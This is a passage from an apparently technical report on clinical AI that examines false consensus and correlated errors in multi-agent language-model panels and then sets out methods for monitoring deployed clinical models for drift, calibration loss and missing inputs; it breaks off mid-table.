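Models from different companies can make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different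 companies. Some of this overlap may be due to faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that choose the right answer will both be marked wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1–0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The study measured errors in probabilities rather than in yes-or-no answers about patients, so the table's 0.77 row is only a rough guide to how a clinical panel would perform.

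### The MedAgentAudit study

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for false consensus in the agents' discussions. Their audit method, MedAgentAudit, covers six published architectures:

- In ColaCare, MedAgents and Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), agents give opinions, a coordinating agent merges them, and the discussion continues until the agents agree or reach a limit.
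- MDAgents gives easy questions to a single agent and harder ones to a group or a series of teams.
- HealthcareAgent has one agent analyse the case and others review the analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.
- ReConcile has no coordinator. Agents revise their answers after reading one another's explanations, and a vote weighted by confidence decides.

All the agents in a panel used the same base model.

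The researchers collected 3,600 logs of these systems at work. GPT-5.2 labelled apparent failures in 720 of them, and two clinical experts condensed the labels into ten failure modes. Two experts then independently applied the list to 360 other logs. They agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa 0.76), and the list covered every failure they found.

For the main audit, the researchers ran each architecture on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with four base models per dataset, for a total of 14,400 cases. Three datasets contain written questions and three contain questions about pathology or radiology images. The cases reuse the same 600 questions, so they are less varied than 14,400 separate questions would be. An automated auditor based on Gemini-3-Flash examined the agents' output at fixed steps and recorded whether each failure was present, without affecting the discussion.

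| Failure | Cases affected | Flags that doctors confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reports an observation that the case does not support | 16.63% | 13 of 20 |
| An agent ignores or misreads the type of input, such as an image | 4.59% | 17 of 20 |
| The system recruits the wrong kind of specialist | 22.71% | 19 of 20 |
| A "specialist" gives only a generic answer | 42.73% | 12 of 20 |
| Agents repeat their initial views | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
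| Agents leave a factual conflict unresolved | 9.33% | 14 of 20 |
| An incorrect consensus suppresses a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |
| Authority bias: the decision relies on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| The decision ignores contradictions in the agents' reasoning | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| The system contradicts itself between rounds | 18.53% | 16 of 20 |

The percentages have different denominators because some failures can occur only in certain systems. For example, the researchers left ReConcile out of the figures for authority bias and suppressed minority opinions because it decides by counting votes.

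#### How reliable the auditor is

To validate the auditor, the researchers sampled 20 flagged and 20 unflagged steps for each failure mode, or 400 in total. Three doctors judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and their majority view served as the correct answer. The auditor's sensitivity was 0.965 and its specificity 0.808. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.845. The doctors rejected 48 of its 200 flags and found six failures it had missed.

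Because the researchers chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps, these scores do not describe how the auditor performs on an ordinary mix of cases. The share of confirmed flags is easier to apply. The doctors confirmed 13 of the 20 flags for authority bias, so the true rate may be closer to 19% than to 29%. This correction is rough, because 20 flags are a small sample and the doctors often disagreed about authority bias (Fleiss' kappa 0.48). The rate of unsupported observations is harder to adjust, because the doctors rejected seven of the 20 flags but also found the failure in two of the 20 unflagged steps.

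### How a discussion goes wrong

In a question about a pathology image, one agent chose the correct answer, A, but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp and concluded that the picture showed an operation. The panel built on this description in its discussion and eventually chose the wrong answer, B, unanimously. A test that scored only the agent's first answer would have marked it as correct.

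In another case, the agents looked at a CT scan of the pelvis. Two specialists kept answer A in the second round, but the synthesizer, the agent that merges the opinions, chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. Deferring to radiology would be more defensible in a hospital, where a radiologist has years of training in reading scans. Here, every agent was the same model with different instructions, so the label was no evidence of expertise.

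Following the majority is not a safe rule either. In a question about a brain scan, a radiology agent correctly reported that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged, but the synthesizer accepted two other agents' answer that they were normal. In this case, trusting the radiology label would have given the right answer. A synthesizer that checks the scan itself does not have to rely on the majority or on an agent's specialty label.

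Agents can also agree on an answer for conflicting reasons. In one case, three specialists all chose answer E but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The coordinating agent treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

### How far to trust the rates

The 98.42% rate of repetition is the hardest to interpret because repeating the first view doesn't make the answer worse if that view is right. MedAgents panels using Gemini answered 93 of 100 MedQA questions correctly, even though the auditor flagged repetition in every MedAgents case. Exam questions also include all the facts, so an agent that agrees with the first answer may have little to add. And because repetition is nearly universal, finding it can't help a hospital tell a good panel from a bad one.

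Repeating the first view is harmful when that view is wrong or when a clinician mistakes the repetition for confirmation. One question concerned a study of ultrasound guidance in which the benefit was limited to 52 of 240 patients. The initial discussion applied the benefit to all patients, and a reviewing agent kept repeating that conclusion, although the study supported only the answer "maybe". To measure the harm, a researcher would have to separate cases where the first view was right from those where it was wrong.

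#### Rising rates in later rounds

Authority bias rose from 35.3% at the first synthesis to 63.2% at the second and 68.8% at the third. The panels usually stop once the agents agree, so the later rounds contain mainly disputed cases. Judging by the audit counts, ColaCare needed a second round in at most 80 of its 2,395 cases, and MedAgents in at most 326 of 2,395. The rise could therefore reflect this change in the mix of cases, or synthesizers could become less critical as a discussion goes on.

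An invented example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are easy and have a 32% rate of authority bias, while the other 100 are disputed and have a 65% rate in every round. The overall first-round rate is (288 + 65) / 1,000 = 35.3%. If only the disputed cases continue, the second-round rate is 65%, even though no synthesizer has become less critical.

The rate of ignored contradictions rose even more steeply, from 3.4% at the first synthesis to 53.2% and then 69.8%. This increase is also more likely to reflect selection, because a synthesizer can't ignore a contradiction in a case that has none. A fair comparison would follow the same disputed cases from one round to the next.

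The choice of cases has the opposite effect on the rate at which panels suppressed a correct minority opinion. That rate, 5.11%, looks low partly because most cases probably had no correct minority opinion to suppress. If 10% of cases had one, the panels suppressed it in about half of those cases.

#### The auditor's own model

Gemini-3-Flash was also one of the audited models. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models used as judges tend to overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge, because the judges accept errors they also make.

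The radiology results may show this problem. In MAC panels, GLM-4.6V answered 81 of 100 questions correctly and Gemini answered 76, yet the auditor flagged unsupported observations in 27% of the audited steps with GLM and only 10% with Gemini. GLM may simply describe images less accurately, even when it answers correctly. An auditor based on another company's model would help settle this.

#### What the questions leave out

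Every question has a fixed list of answers. Most of the image questions allow only yes or no, so any two agents that get the same one wrong must give the same answer. No agent can order another test, ask the patient something or wait for the next blood result, although one of these is often the right response to disagreement. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmarks leave out patients' preferences, local constraints and communication with clinicians. Panels that use tools or search a live record may fail in ways that are not on the list of failure types.

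### Remedies and what they cost

#### Blind first opinions

The easiest remedy is to have each agent answer before it sees any other agent's answer. The orchestrator only has to hold back the messages, so this requires no extra calls and the agents can work at the same time. Several of the audited architectures already do this, but their agents still mostly repeated themselves afterwards, so blind answers don't guarantee that any agent will check the evidence later. They are useful for testing because they record what each agent concluded before the others could influence it. MedAgentAudit did not measure their effect separately.

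#### An assigned dissenter

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, added an agent that objects when the others agree too easily, and objects more forcefully when they agree quickly and uncritically. They call it the Catfish Agent, after the idea that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving.

The researchers tested the dissenter on difficult MedQA questions with GPT-4o as the base model. Accuracy was 36% without the dissenter, 39% when it challenged only the moderator, 44% when it challenged only the specialists, and 50% when it challenged both. On questions of intermediate difficulty, the share on which agents agreed without discussion fell from 61.8% (21 of 34) to 17.1% (6 of 35).

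The samples are small. If the test used about 100 questions, as the round percentages suggest, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gain would run from roughly zero to 28 points. Some of the gain may also come from the extra calls a dissenter causes.

A larger problem is that the questions were so hard that most of the original answers were wrong. Suppose a dissenter corrects 25% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A panel that starts at 36% accuracy rises to 50%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 88% because it has many more right answers to spoil. A hospital might want to use the dissenter only when the panel is likely to be wrong, but such cases are hard to identify if the agents all agree.

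#### Different base models

In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared panels of three doctor agents. In some panels all three agents used the same model, while the mixed panel used one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct diagnosis first.

| Cases | Best single model | Best panel using one model | Mixed panel |
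|---|---|---|---|
| 165 complex case reports | 32.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| 370 rare-disease cases (LIRICAL) | 36.2% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| 88 rare-disease cases (HMS) | 47.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| 40 rare-disease cases (MME) | 30.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% |

The mixed panel beat the best panel using one model by only one case among the 165 reports and two among the 40 rare-disease cases. On the largest set, a single model did slightly better than the mixed panel, although the mixed panel was more likely to include the correct diagnosis in its top ten.

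Mixing models did not prevent false consensus. In 7% to 14% of cases on three of the four datasets, the mixed panel left out a correct diagnosis that a comparison system had included. Yuan and colleagues attribute these losses to agents that converged on the same wrong answer and overrode a correct one. The panel still usually gained more correct diagnoses than it lost.

The choice of supervisor also affected accuracy. When Gemini replaced OpenAI's o4-mini as the supervisor of three o4-mini doctors, the share of correct first diagnoses on the 40-case set rose from 15% to 32.5%. Gemini alone scored 30% on these cases, so the new supervisor may have done much of the diagnosing itself.

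The mixed panel was not always the most expensive, because some panels using only Gemini or Claude had longer conversations. But every panel could take up to 13 turns, and Yuan and colleagues consider the delay a serious obstacle in emergency triage. A hospital using the mixed panel would also have to manage three suppliers. In a chain, a poorly matched model can cancel out any benefit from mixing, as in the Stanford experiment. A good way to choose models is to measure which ones fail on different local cases, since models from different companies can still make the same errors.

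#### A return to the source data

The synthesizer could check each important observation against the original image or record before merging the opinions. Zhu and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Some indirect support comes from Sun and colleagues' puzzles, where recalculating a partner's answer helped, and from AgentRx, where the best-ranking multi-agent design let the final judge see most of the original data.

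The check requires at least one more call, with the full record or image as input. A synthesizer that uses the same model as the other agents could mistake the same label for a clamp, so a different model or a person would be better for checking images.

#### Showing clinicians the vote

Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the vote, the dissenting reasons and any changes between rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest a warning when agents disagree strongly. Neither study tested whether this improves clinicians' decisions. The added information would take time to read, and it could mislead clinicians if they treat a 3–0 vote by three copies of one model as three independent opinions. The display should therefore include how often similar votes have been right in local cases.

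### A test for a panel

To measure how well a panel's agreement predicts a correct answer, a reviewer needs a few hundred local cases with known correct answers. The reviewer saves each agent's answer before the discussion and compares it with the final result. The numbers below are from an invented example in which three agents each answer 200 yes-or-no questions and get 80% of them right.

| First vote | Cases | Majority right before discussion | Panel right after discussion |
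|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 152 | 132 | 131 |
| 2–1 | 48 | 36 | 35 |
| Total | 200 | 168 | 166 |

All three agents were wrong in 20 of the 200 cases. If their errors were independent, this would happen in only one or two cases (0.8%). The 152 unanimous first votes were right 87% of the time, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is far below the 98.5% expected if the agents' errors were independent.

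The discussion did not improve accuracy in this example, so the hospital could save time and money by skipping it and counting the first votes. The reviewer should also count how many wrong majorities the discussion corrected and how many right ones it overturned, because the totals show only the net change. Correcting six and overturning eight would produce the same fall from 168 to 166 as overturning two. The reviewer should also ask a single agent each question three times and count those votes, since this is cheaper than a panel.

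The next step is to see whether the panel responds to evidence or only to the other agents:

| Change to the case | What a sound panel should do |
|---|---|
| Put a false finding in one agent's first opinion | Notice that the finding is not in the source |
| Swap the labels "radiologist" and "surgeon" but keep the opinions the same | Give the same final answer |
| Have two agents argue for a wrong answer while a third cites the record for the right one | Check the record and follow the minority |
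| Have one agent object to a right answer without evidence | Keep the right answer |
| Remove the image or the decisive laboratory result | Report that it is missing and avoid a confident answer |

The reviewer should test the third and fourth changes together, because a synthesizer that always adopts the dissenting answer would pass one test and fail the other. The reviewer should also rerun unchanged cases to see how often the answer varies by chance.

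The last change is the easiest to make and may be the most revealing. If three agents still agree on what a scan shows after the reviewer removes it, their agreement can't be based on the scan.

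## Monitoring each deployed model for drift

Tests before launch show only how a system performed at the time. Patients, hospital practices and records change afterwards, so someone has to keep measuring its performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

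*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring deployed models but offered few standard methods or action thresholds and little evidence from routine care. Most of the existing evidence concerns predictive models, because an analyst can compare a risk score with what happened to the patient.

### Where drift comes from

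Drift can start with the patients, the disease, clinical practice, documentation or equipment, and its source determines the remedy. For example, a new disease may require retraining the model, while a faulty analyser needs a technician to fix it.

| Source | Example | Effect on a model that predicts kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A nursing home opens nearby | The model sees more patients of a kind that was rare in its training data |
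| Disease | A new virus damages the kidneys | The same vital signs now mean a higher risk |
| Clinical practice | Doctors stop using a drug that harms the kidneys | Predictions become too high |
| Documentation | A new form no longer asks about kidney disease | The same patient produces different inputs |
| Equipment | A new analyser reads creatinine 5% too high | A patient at 106 micromoles per litre reads 111 and crosses a limit of 110 |

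Real hospitals also change their documentation, as the invented department did with its new triage template. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied records from a Boston hospital that switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to the much larger ICD-10 set. They trained separate models on each year's records from 2008 to 2019 to predict death in hospital, then tested each model on every year. The years fell into two groups, before and after the switch, and the switch was associated with worse predictions, even though the researchers had mapped both sets of codes to the same broad categories.

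The models used only codes and basic facts such as age and sex, so a model that also uses vital signs might be less affected. The anonymised dates could also be wrong by up to a year, which makes it hard to rule out other changes around the same time.

One event can have several of these effects. Within a few weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed the diseases hospitals saw, the patients who came in and the way doctors treated them. Other models and software updates can also cause drift, and the next section covers both.

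### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

The jump in Epic Sepsis Model alerts in early 2020 is probably the best-known case of sudden drift in a clinical model. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They applied the same threshold everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

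| Start of week, relative to first case | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same day | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

As mentioned earlier, alerts rose 43% and inpatients fell 35%, so the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. These changes are between the week that began 21 days before the first case and the week that began 21 days after it.

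Part of that increase arose because hospitals cancelled planned operations, and the patients who stayed away were probably healthier than those who remained. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced only the same 953 alerts a day as before, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from patients whose illness the model scored highly.

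Wong and colleagues did not compare the alerts with outcomes, so their study can't show whether the model became less accurate. Xu and colleagues nevertheless cite the 43% rise as an example of a model losing accuracy over time. An invented model shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and 8% of patients have sepsis. It raises an alert for 9.4% of patients, and 51% of those alerts are correct. Two very different changes would increase the share of patients with an alert to 21%:

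- The share of patients with sepsis rises to 29%, and the model works as well as before. Now 83% of alerts are correct.
- The share with sepsis stays at 8%, but specificity falls to 82% because the new virus resembles sepsis. Now 22% of alerts are correct.

Someone who only counted alerts could not tell these apart.

The increase was a problem even if the alerts were accurate. Every alert takes a nurse's time, and many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so it may not have suited patients with COVID-19. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many alerts, and the university paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

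### Six years of triage in Western Australia

Slower drift is harder for staff to notice. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model to predict from triage information whether an emergency patient would need admission. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital near Perth in 2016 and 2017, then replayed 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time.

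The sum of the patients' predicted risks gives a forecast of the day's admissions, which a bed manager could use for planning. Bed error is the difference between this forecast and the actual number of admissions. The researchers compared an unchanged model with one retrained every six months and another retrained every quarter, each time on all earlier data.

| | Training period | Unchanged, 2018–2023 | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
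|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Mean daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

(The paper's abstract gives the bed errors of the two retrained models in reverse order. The order here follows its results table.)

The unchanged model's average AUROC was slightly higher than in training, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have seen little cause for concern. But the model's forecasts were off by an average of 7.42 beds, about 12% of the roughly 62 daily admissions, and by 13.1 beds in the worst quarter.

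The training error of 0.04 beds is too small to be a typical day's error, so forecasts that were too high on some days must have cancelled out forecasts that were too low on others. The measure therefore reflects only steady bias, and the average size of the daily error, ignoring direction, was at least as large.

A change in the admission rate may explain part of that bias. About 31% of visits in the training years ended in admission, compared with 28% in 2022. With 206 visits a day, a model whose forecasts still reflected the old rate would overestimate admissions by about five a day.

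Retraining helped but did not stop the drift. The retrained models' bed errors still increased over the six years, even as their AUROC improved. The errors may have increased because each retraining used every visit since 2016, so recent patients made up only a small part of the data. The two schedules' results (4.02 and 4.48) were not detectably different, so the only reason to prefer half-yearly retraining is that it requires less work.

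The study covers one hospital over a period that included a pandemic. It was also a replay in which nobody acted on the forecasts, so it can't show whether better forecasts would have shortened patients' waits for beds.

### Four systems after launch

Kopanitsa observed the four deployed systems mentioned earlier for 18 to 24 months each. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. System A predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MRI scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days.

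The study measured calibration partly by its slope. To calculate this, an analyst fits a line that relates the predictions to what happened:

log odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log odds of the predicted risk

A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The table gives each measure before launch, in the first six months, and after that.

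| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Label delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care transfer | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: outcome after a scan | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 7–30 days |

System A's intercept fell to −0.36 in the last period. If this value and the slope of 0.71 describe the same line, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to a real risk of about 65%, and a prediction of 50% to about 41%. A rule to call the emergency team at a predicted risk of 50% would have called it for many patients whose real risk was below 50%.

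In Systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened before discrimination did. In the first six months, their AUROC fell by 0.01, which is within the margin of error, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. System C showed a weaker version of the same pattern. System D did not follow it. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four. A hospital should therefore monitor both calibration and discrimination.

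#### Missing and late inputs

Calibration worsened as more inputs went missing or arrived late. In System A, an increase of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a calibration slope 0.42 standard deviations lower. The equivalent figure for a change in patient demographics was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and form fields that staff had not yet completed.

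These changes appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration, and a hospital can see them as soon as the model runs. They are therefore a promising early warning, although the study does not report how many weeks' notice they gave.

The study's four systems all belonged to one organization, and Kopanitsa kept them anonymous, so nobody else can check what changed in the hospital at the time. The study was observational, with only about two dozen monthly measurements per system, and two things that get worse over two years will tend to look related. Because all four systems deteriorated, the study can't show how often missing inputs would raise an alarm about a model that still works well.

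### When outcomes arrive late

Label delay limits how quickly a hospital can detect a loss of accuracy. Suppose a fault begins on 1 March in a model that predicts outcomes within 30 days. The last patients of March complete their follow-up on 30 April, so the hospital cannot review March's calibration until May. By then, the fault has affected two months of patients.

Reviewing a model before all outcomes have been recorded can make its predictions look too high. If 12% of patients eventually have the outcome but only half of those outcomes have reached the record, the observed rate is 6%, and a perfectly calibrated model will seem to predict twice the true risk. The review should include only patients whose whole follow-up period has passed.

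Even complete labels can be misleading once staff act on a model's predictions. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the record.

#### A year's wait for the answer

Morse, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model*, tested what a hospital can learn about a model before it can measure the model's accuracy. Their model predicted which children would develop chronic kidney disease 3 to 12 months after a hospital stay. It ran silently on 1,270 admissions to a children's hospital at Stanford. The researchers had all the inputs by 1 October 2019 but could not measure the model's accuracy until a year later.

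Meanwhile, they compared the new data with the 4,879 older admissions behind the model, using three checks that need no outcomes:

- They compared the average of each input. Of 75 inputs, 66 differed significantly.
- They trained a second model, called a membership model, to tell old records from new ones. Its AUROC was 0.71.
- They compared the distributions of predicted risks, which also differed significantly.

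The outcome data later showed that the kidney model's AUROC had fallen from 0.76 to 0.63, so the warnings from all three checks a year earlier were correct.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one model over one period. The 66 inputs are not independent warnings, since 48 of the 75 described whether a child had acute kidney injury and how severe it was. 70% of the children had too few follow-up blood tests to show whether they had developed the disease. Only 20 confirmed cases remained, so the AUROC of 0.63 has a margin of error of about 0.13.

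The missing follow-up may also explain some of the apparent drift. Acute kidney injury occurred in 37.7% of the older admissions and 19.1% of the newer ones. Morse and colleagues suggest that better prevention may be partly responsible, as the hospital joined a project in 2016 to reduce kidney injury. But the older data included only children with at least two follow-up blood tests, which most of the newer patients did not have. Doctors probably order such tests more often for children whose kidneys have already been injured. Some of the difference could therefore have existed on the first day, which would make it data mismatch.

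### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is a common way to measure how far an input or a risk score has moved. An analyst divides its values into bins and compares the expected share of patients in each bin, *e*, with the actual share, *a*:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

Suppose half of a department's patients used to be under 50, 30% were 50 to 75, and 20% were over 75. After a nursing home opens, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

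| Age | e | a | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 50 to 75 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 75 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The products add up to a PSI of 0.24. Both terms are positive because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a fall in one bin cannot cancel a rise in another.

The index comes from banking, where lenders use it to check credit models before they know who will repay. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule of thumb. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. By this rule, doubling the share of patients over 75 still counts as a small change.

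The rule ignores the number of patients and bins. With 50 patients a week and ten equal bins, chance alone would push the index above 0.25 in at least a fifth of weeks. If a bin is empty, the index becomes infinite. An analyst can avoid most of these problems by using fewer bins and longer periods, or by simulating how much the index varies when nothing has changed.

Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough data they detect trivial changes. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues with 100,000 customers, a rise in the share of men from 50% to 50.5% was highly significant (p = 0.0015), but its PSI was 0.0001.

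#### High values without harm

Suppose the true risks of kidney injury in the three age groups are 5%, 10% and 20%, and the model predicts them correctly. As the department's patients get older, the average risk rises from 9.5% to 12.5%, and the model's average prediction rises with it. The PSI is 0.24, but the model is as accurate as before.

Similar shifts can also have different consequences in real data. Williams and colleagues also trained a membership model, with an AUROC of 0.70, almost the same as in the Stanford study. Yet the Perth model's discrimination held up, while the Stanford model's fell sharply. In Perth, the PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, so an alarm set at that level would have sounded almost continuously for six years, including quarters when the bed forecast was good.

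#### Low values without safety

Now suppose the age groups stay the same, but better care reduces their risks to 3%, 6% and 12%. The PSI for age is zero, but the model predicts an average risk of 9.5% when the true average is 5.7%. This is concept drift, which no comparison of inputs can detect.

The index can also miss a serious fault that affects few patients. Before the new triage template, 20% of patients in the invented emergency department had kidney disease in their recorded history. Suppose half the nurses find another place to type the history, so the share falls to 10%. The PSI is only 0.08, which counts as no substantial change, but half the patients with kidney disease have lost the warning that protects them from ketorolac.

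Changes in two inputs can also offset each other. If one raises the predicted risks and the other lowers them, the distribution of scores may hardly move, so the analyst has to check the important inputs individually. Dolin and colleagues therefore test separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance.

### A monitoring procedure

#### Baseline

The baseline should come from the live feed, either during a silent trial or in the first weeks of use, and should include every patient the model will score. The Stanford kidney study shows what can happen when the older data include only patients with follow-up. The hospital should keep this baseline even if it also compares each month with the one before. If a share rises by half a percentage point a month, no monthly comparison will look alarming, but the share will have risen by 12 points after two years.

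#### Inputs, outputs and staff responses

| Signal | When it is available | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Missing and impossible values, delays, PSI of the most important inputs |
| Outputs | At once | Share of patients flagged, average risk, failed runs |
| Staff responses | Hours to days | Overrides, complaints, IT tickets |
| Outcomes | After the label delay | Expected and observed cases, AUROC, positive predictive value |

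*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends similar signals. It suggests a weekly or monthly review, with an extra one after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a system update. But overrides may be a poor sign of drift. In the two systems where Kopanitsa could measure how staff responded to alerts, the responses were not clearly related to calibration. Nurses' complaints at Michigan were a more useful sign.

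Some checks can be very simple. A creatinine of 2.3 micromoles per litre is almost certainly an error, so counting implausible values would reveal the hypothetical department's unit error on the first day.

For some tasks, other models can help assess a deployed model's result for each patient. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a group of models that estimates how uncertain a brain-bleed detector's result is and shows clinicians the estimate. Like a panel, such a group can agree with a wrong result because it makes the same mistake as the detector.

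Language-model agents often produce no risk score, so there is nothing to calibrate. A hospital can still count how often an agent's messages fail the format check, how often the agent marks a field "not assessed", and how often doctors change its proposals. Each month, a clinician can also compare a random sample of the agent's summaries with the original records. These checks are sensible extensions of the methods for predictive models, but the studies above did not test them on agents.

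#### Calibration by period and by group

The simplest calibration check compares the number of cases the model predicted with the number that occurred. The fewer the cases, the longer the period each comparison should cover. If the model predicts 20 cases, the actual number can easily fall anywhere from 12 to 29 by chance. With 100 predicted cases, the range is about 81 to 120. A small unit may need to review calibration quarterly and check the model's inputs weekly in between.

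As in the ten-patient example, a correct total can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model predicts 30 cases among 600 ward patients and 20 among 200 emergency patients, and the hospital observes 18 and 32. The predicted total of 50 is correct, but the model overestimates ward cases by two-thirds and underestimates emergency cases by more than a third. The hospital should also compare predicted and observed cases by age, sex, ethnicity and language, combining data from several periods when a group is small.

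#### Alarm thresholds

Thresholds can come from a signal's own history. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with a sepsis alert in Wong and colleagues' 24 hospitals averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. A common rule sets the alarm three standard deviations from the average, which here is 10.3%. The share crossed this line in the week that began seven days after the first case, when it reached 10.6%. The total number of alerts did not cross its own line until two weeks later, because the hospitals were emptying. (Pooled data from 24 hospitals are unusually steady, and a single hospital would need wider limits.)

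Slow drift may never cross such a line. A second rule can flag a run of small deviations, such as eight weeks in a row above the average, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

Staff will learn to ignore alarms if there are too many. If a hospital tracks 20 signals a week and sets each limit at two standard deviations, it should expect about one false alarm every week. At three standard deviations, it should expect one about every four months.

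*Policy Cards* (2025) gives an example of written thresholds for a triage agent, with alarms when any vital sign is missing, confidence is below 0.8 or intake takes more than five minutes. A hospital would need to test these proposed thresholds before using them. If one patient in ten arrives without a blood pressure reading, for example, the missing-vital-sign alarm will sound repeatedly throughout the day.

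It helps to set two drift thresholds, one that starts an investigation and another that pauses the model. They should depend on how much harm a missed fault could cause, so a model that proposes drug doses needs tighter thresholds than one that forecasts demand for beds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends resetting thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes to the system. Before resetting them, the hospital should check that it isn't redefining a fault as normal.

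#### An owner

Someone has to read the results and act on them. IHI, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reports that some organizations assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. This covers the necessary skills, but each person can assume another is handling an alarm. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, recommends one named steward for each model, with a safety board and a written plan for when to pause, recalibrate or retire the model.

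IHI warns that most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor outcomes comprehensively. A hospital with limited resources could start by tracking missing inputs and the share of patients flagged, which cost little to count, and reserve the slower outcome reviews for the models that could do the most harm.

The steward, or a deputy on nights and weekends, needs the authority to pause a model without waiting for a committee. The plan should also cover how staff will do the model's job while it is off. Nurses who have relied on a sepsis alert for two years may not go back to checking for sepsis themselves unless someone tells them the alert is off.

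## Controlling changes that spread from one model to another

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent records. But once doctors act on a model's predictions, those records partly reflect the model's effects. Retraining on them can make a good model worse, and the same records can also affect other models trained on them. Language-model agents pass changes on more directly, because each one takes the previous one's output as input.

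### How a useful model spoils its own data

Suppose the kidney-injury model in the invented emergency department flags 100 of 1,000 patients. With usual care, 60 of the 100 would develop kidney injury. The flags prompt doctors to stop harmful drugs and give fluids, which prevents half of those injuries. Another 40 injuries occur among the 900 unflagged patients.

| | With usual care | In the record after launch |
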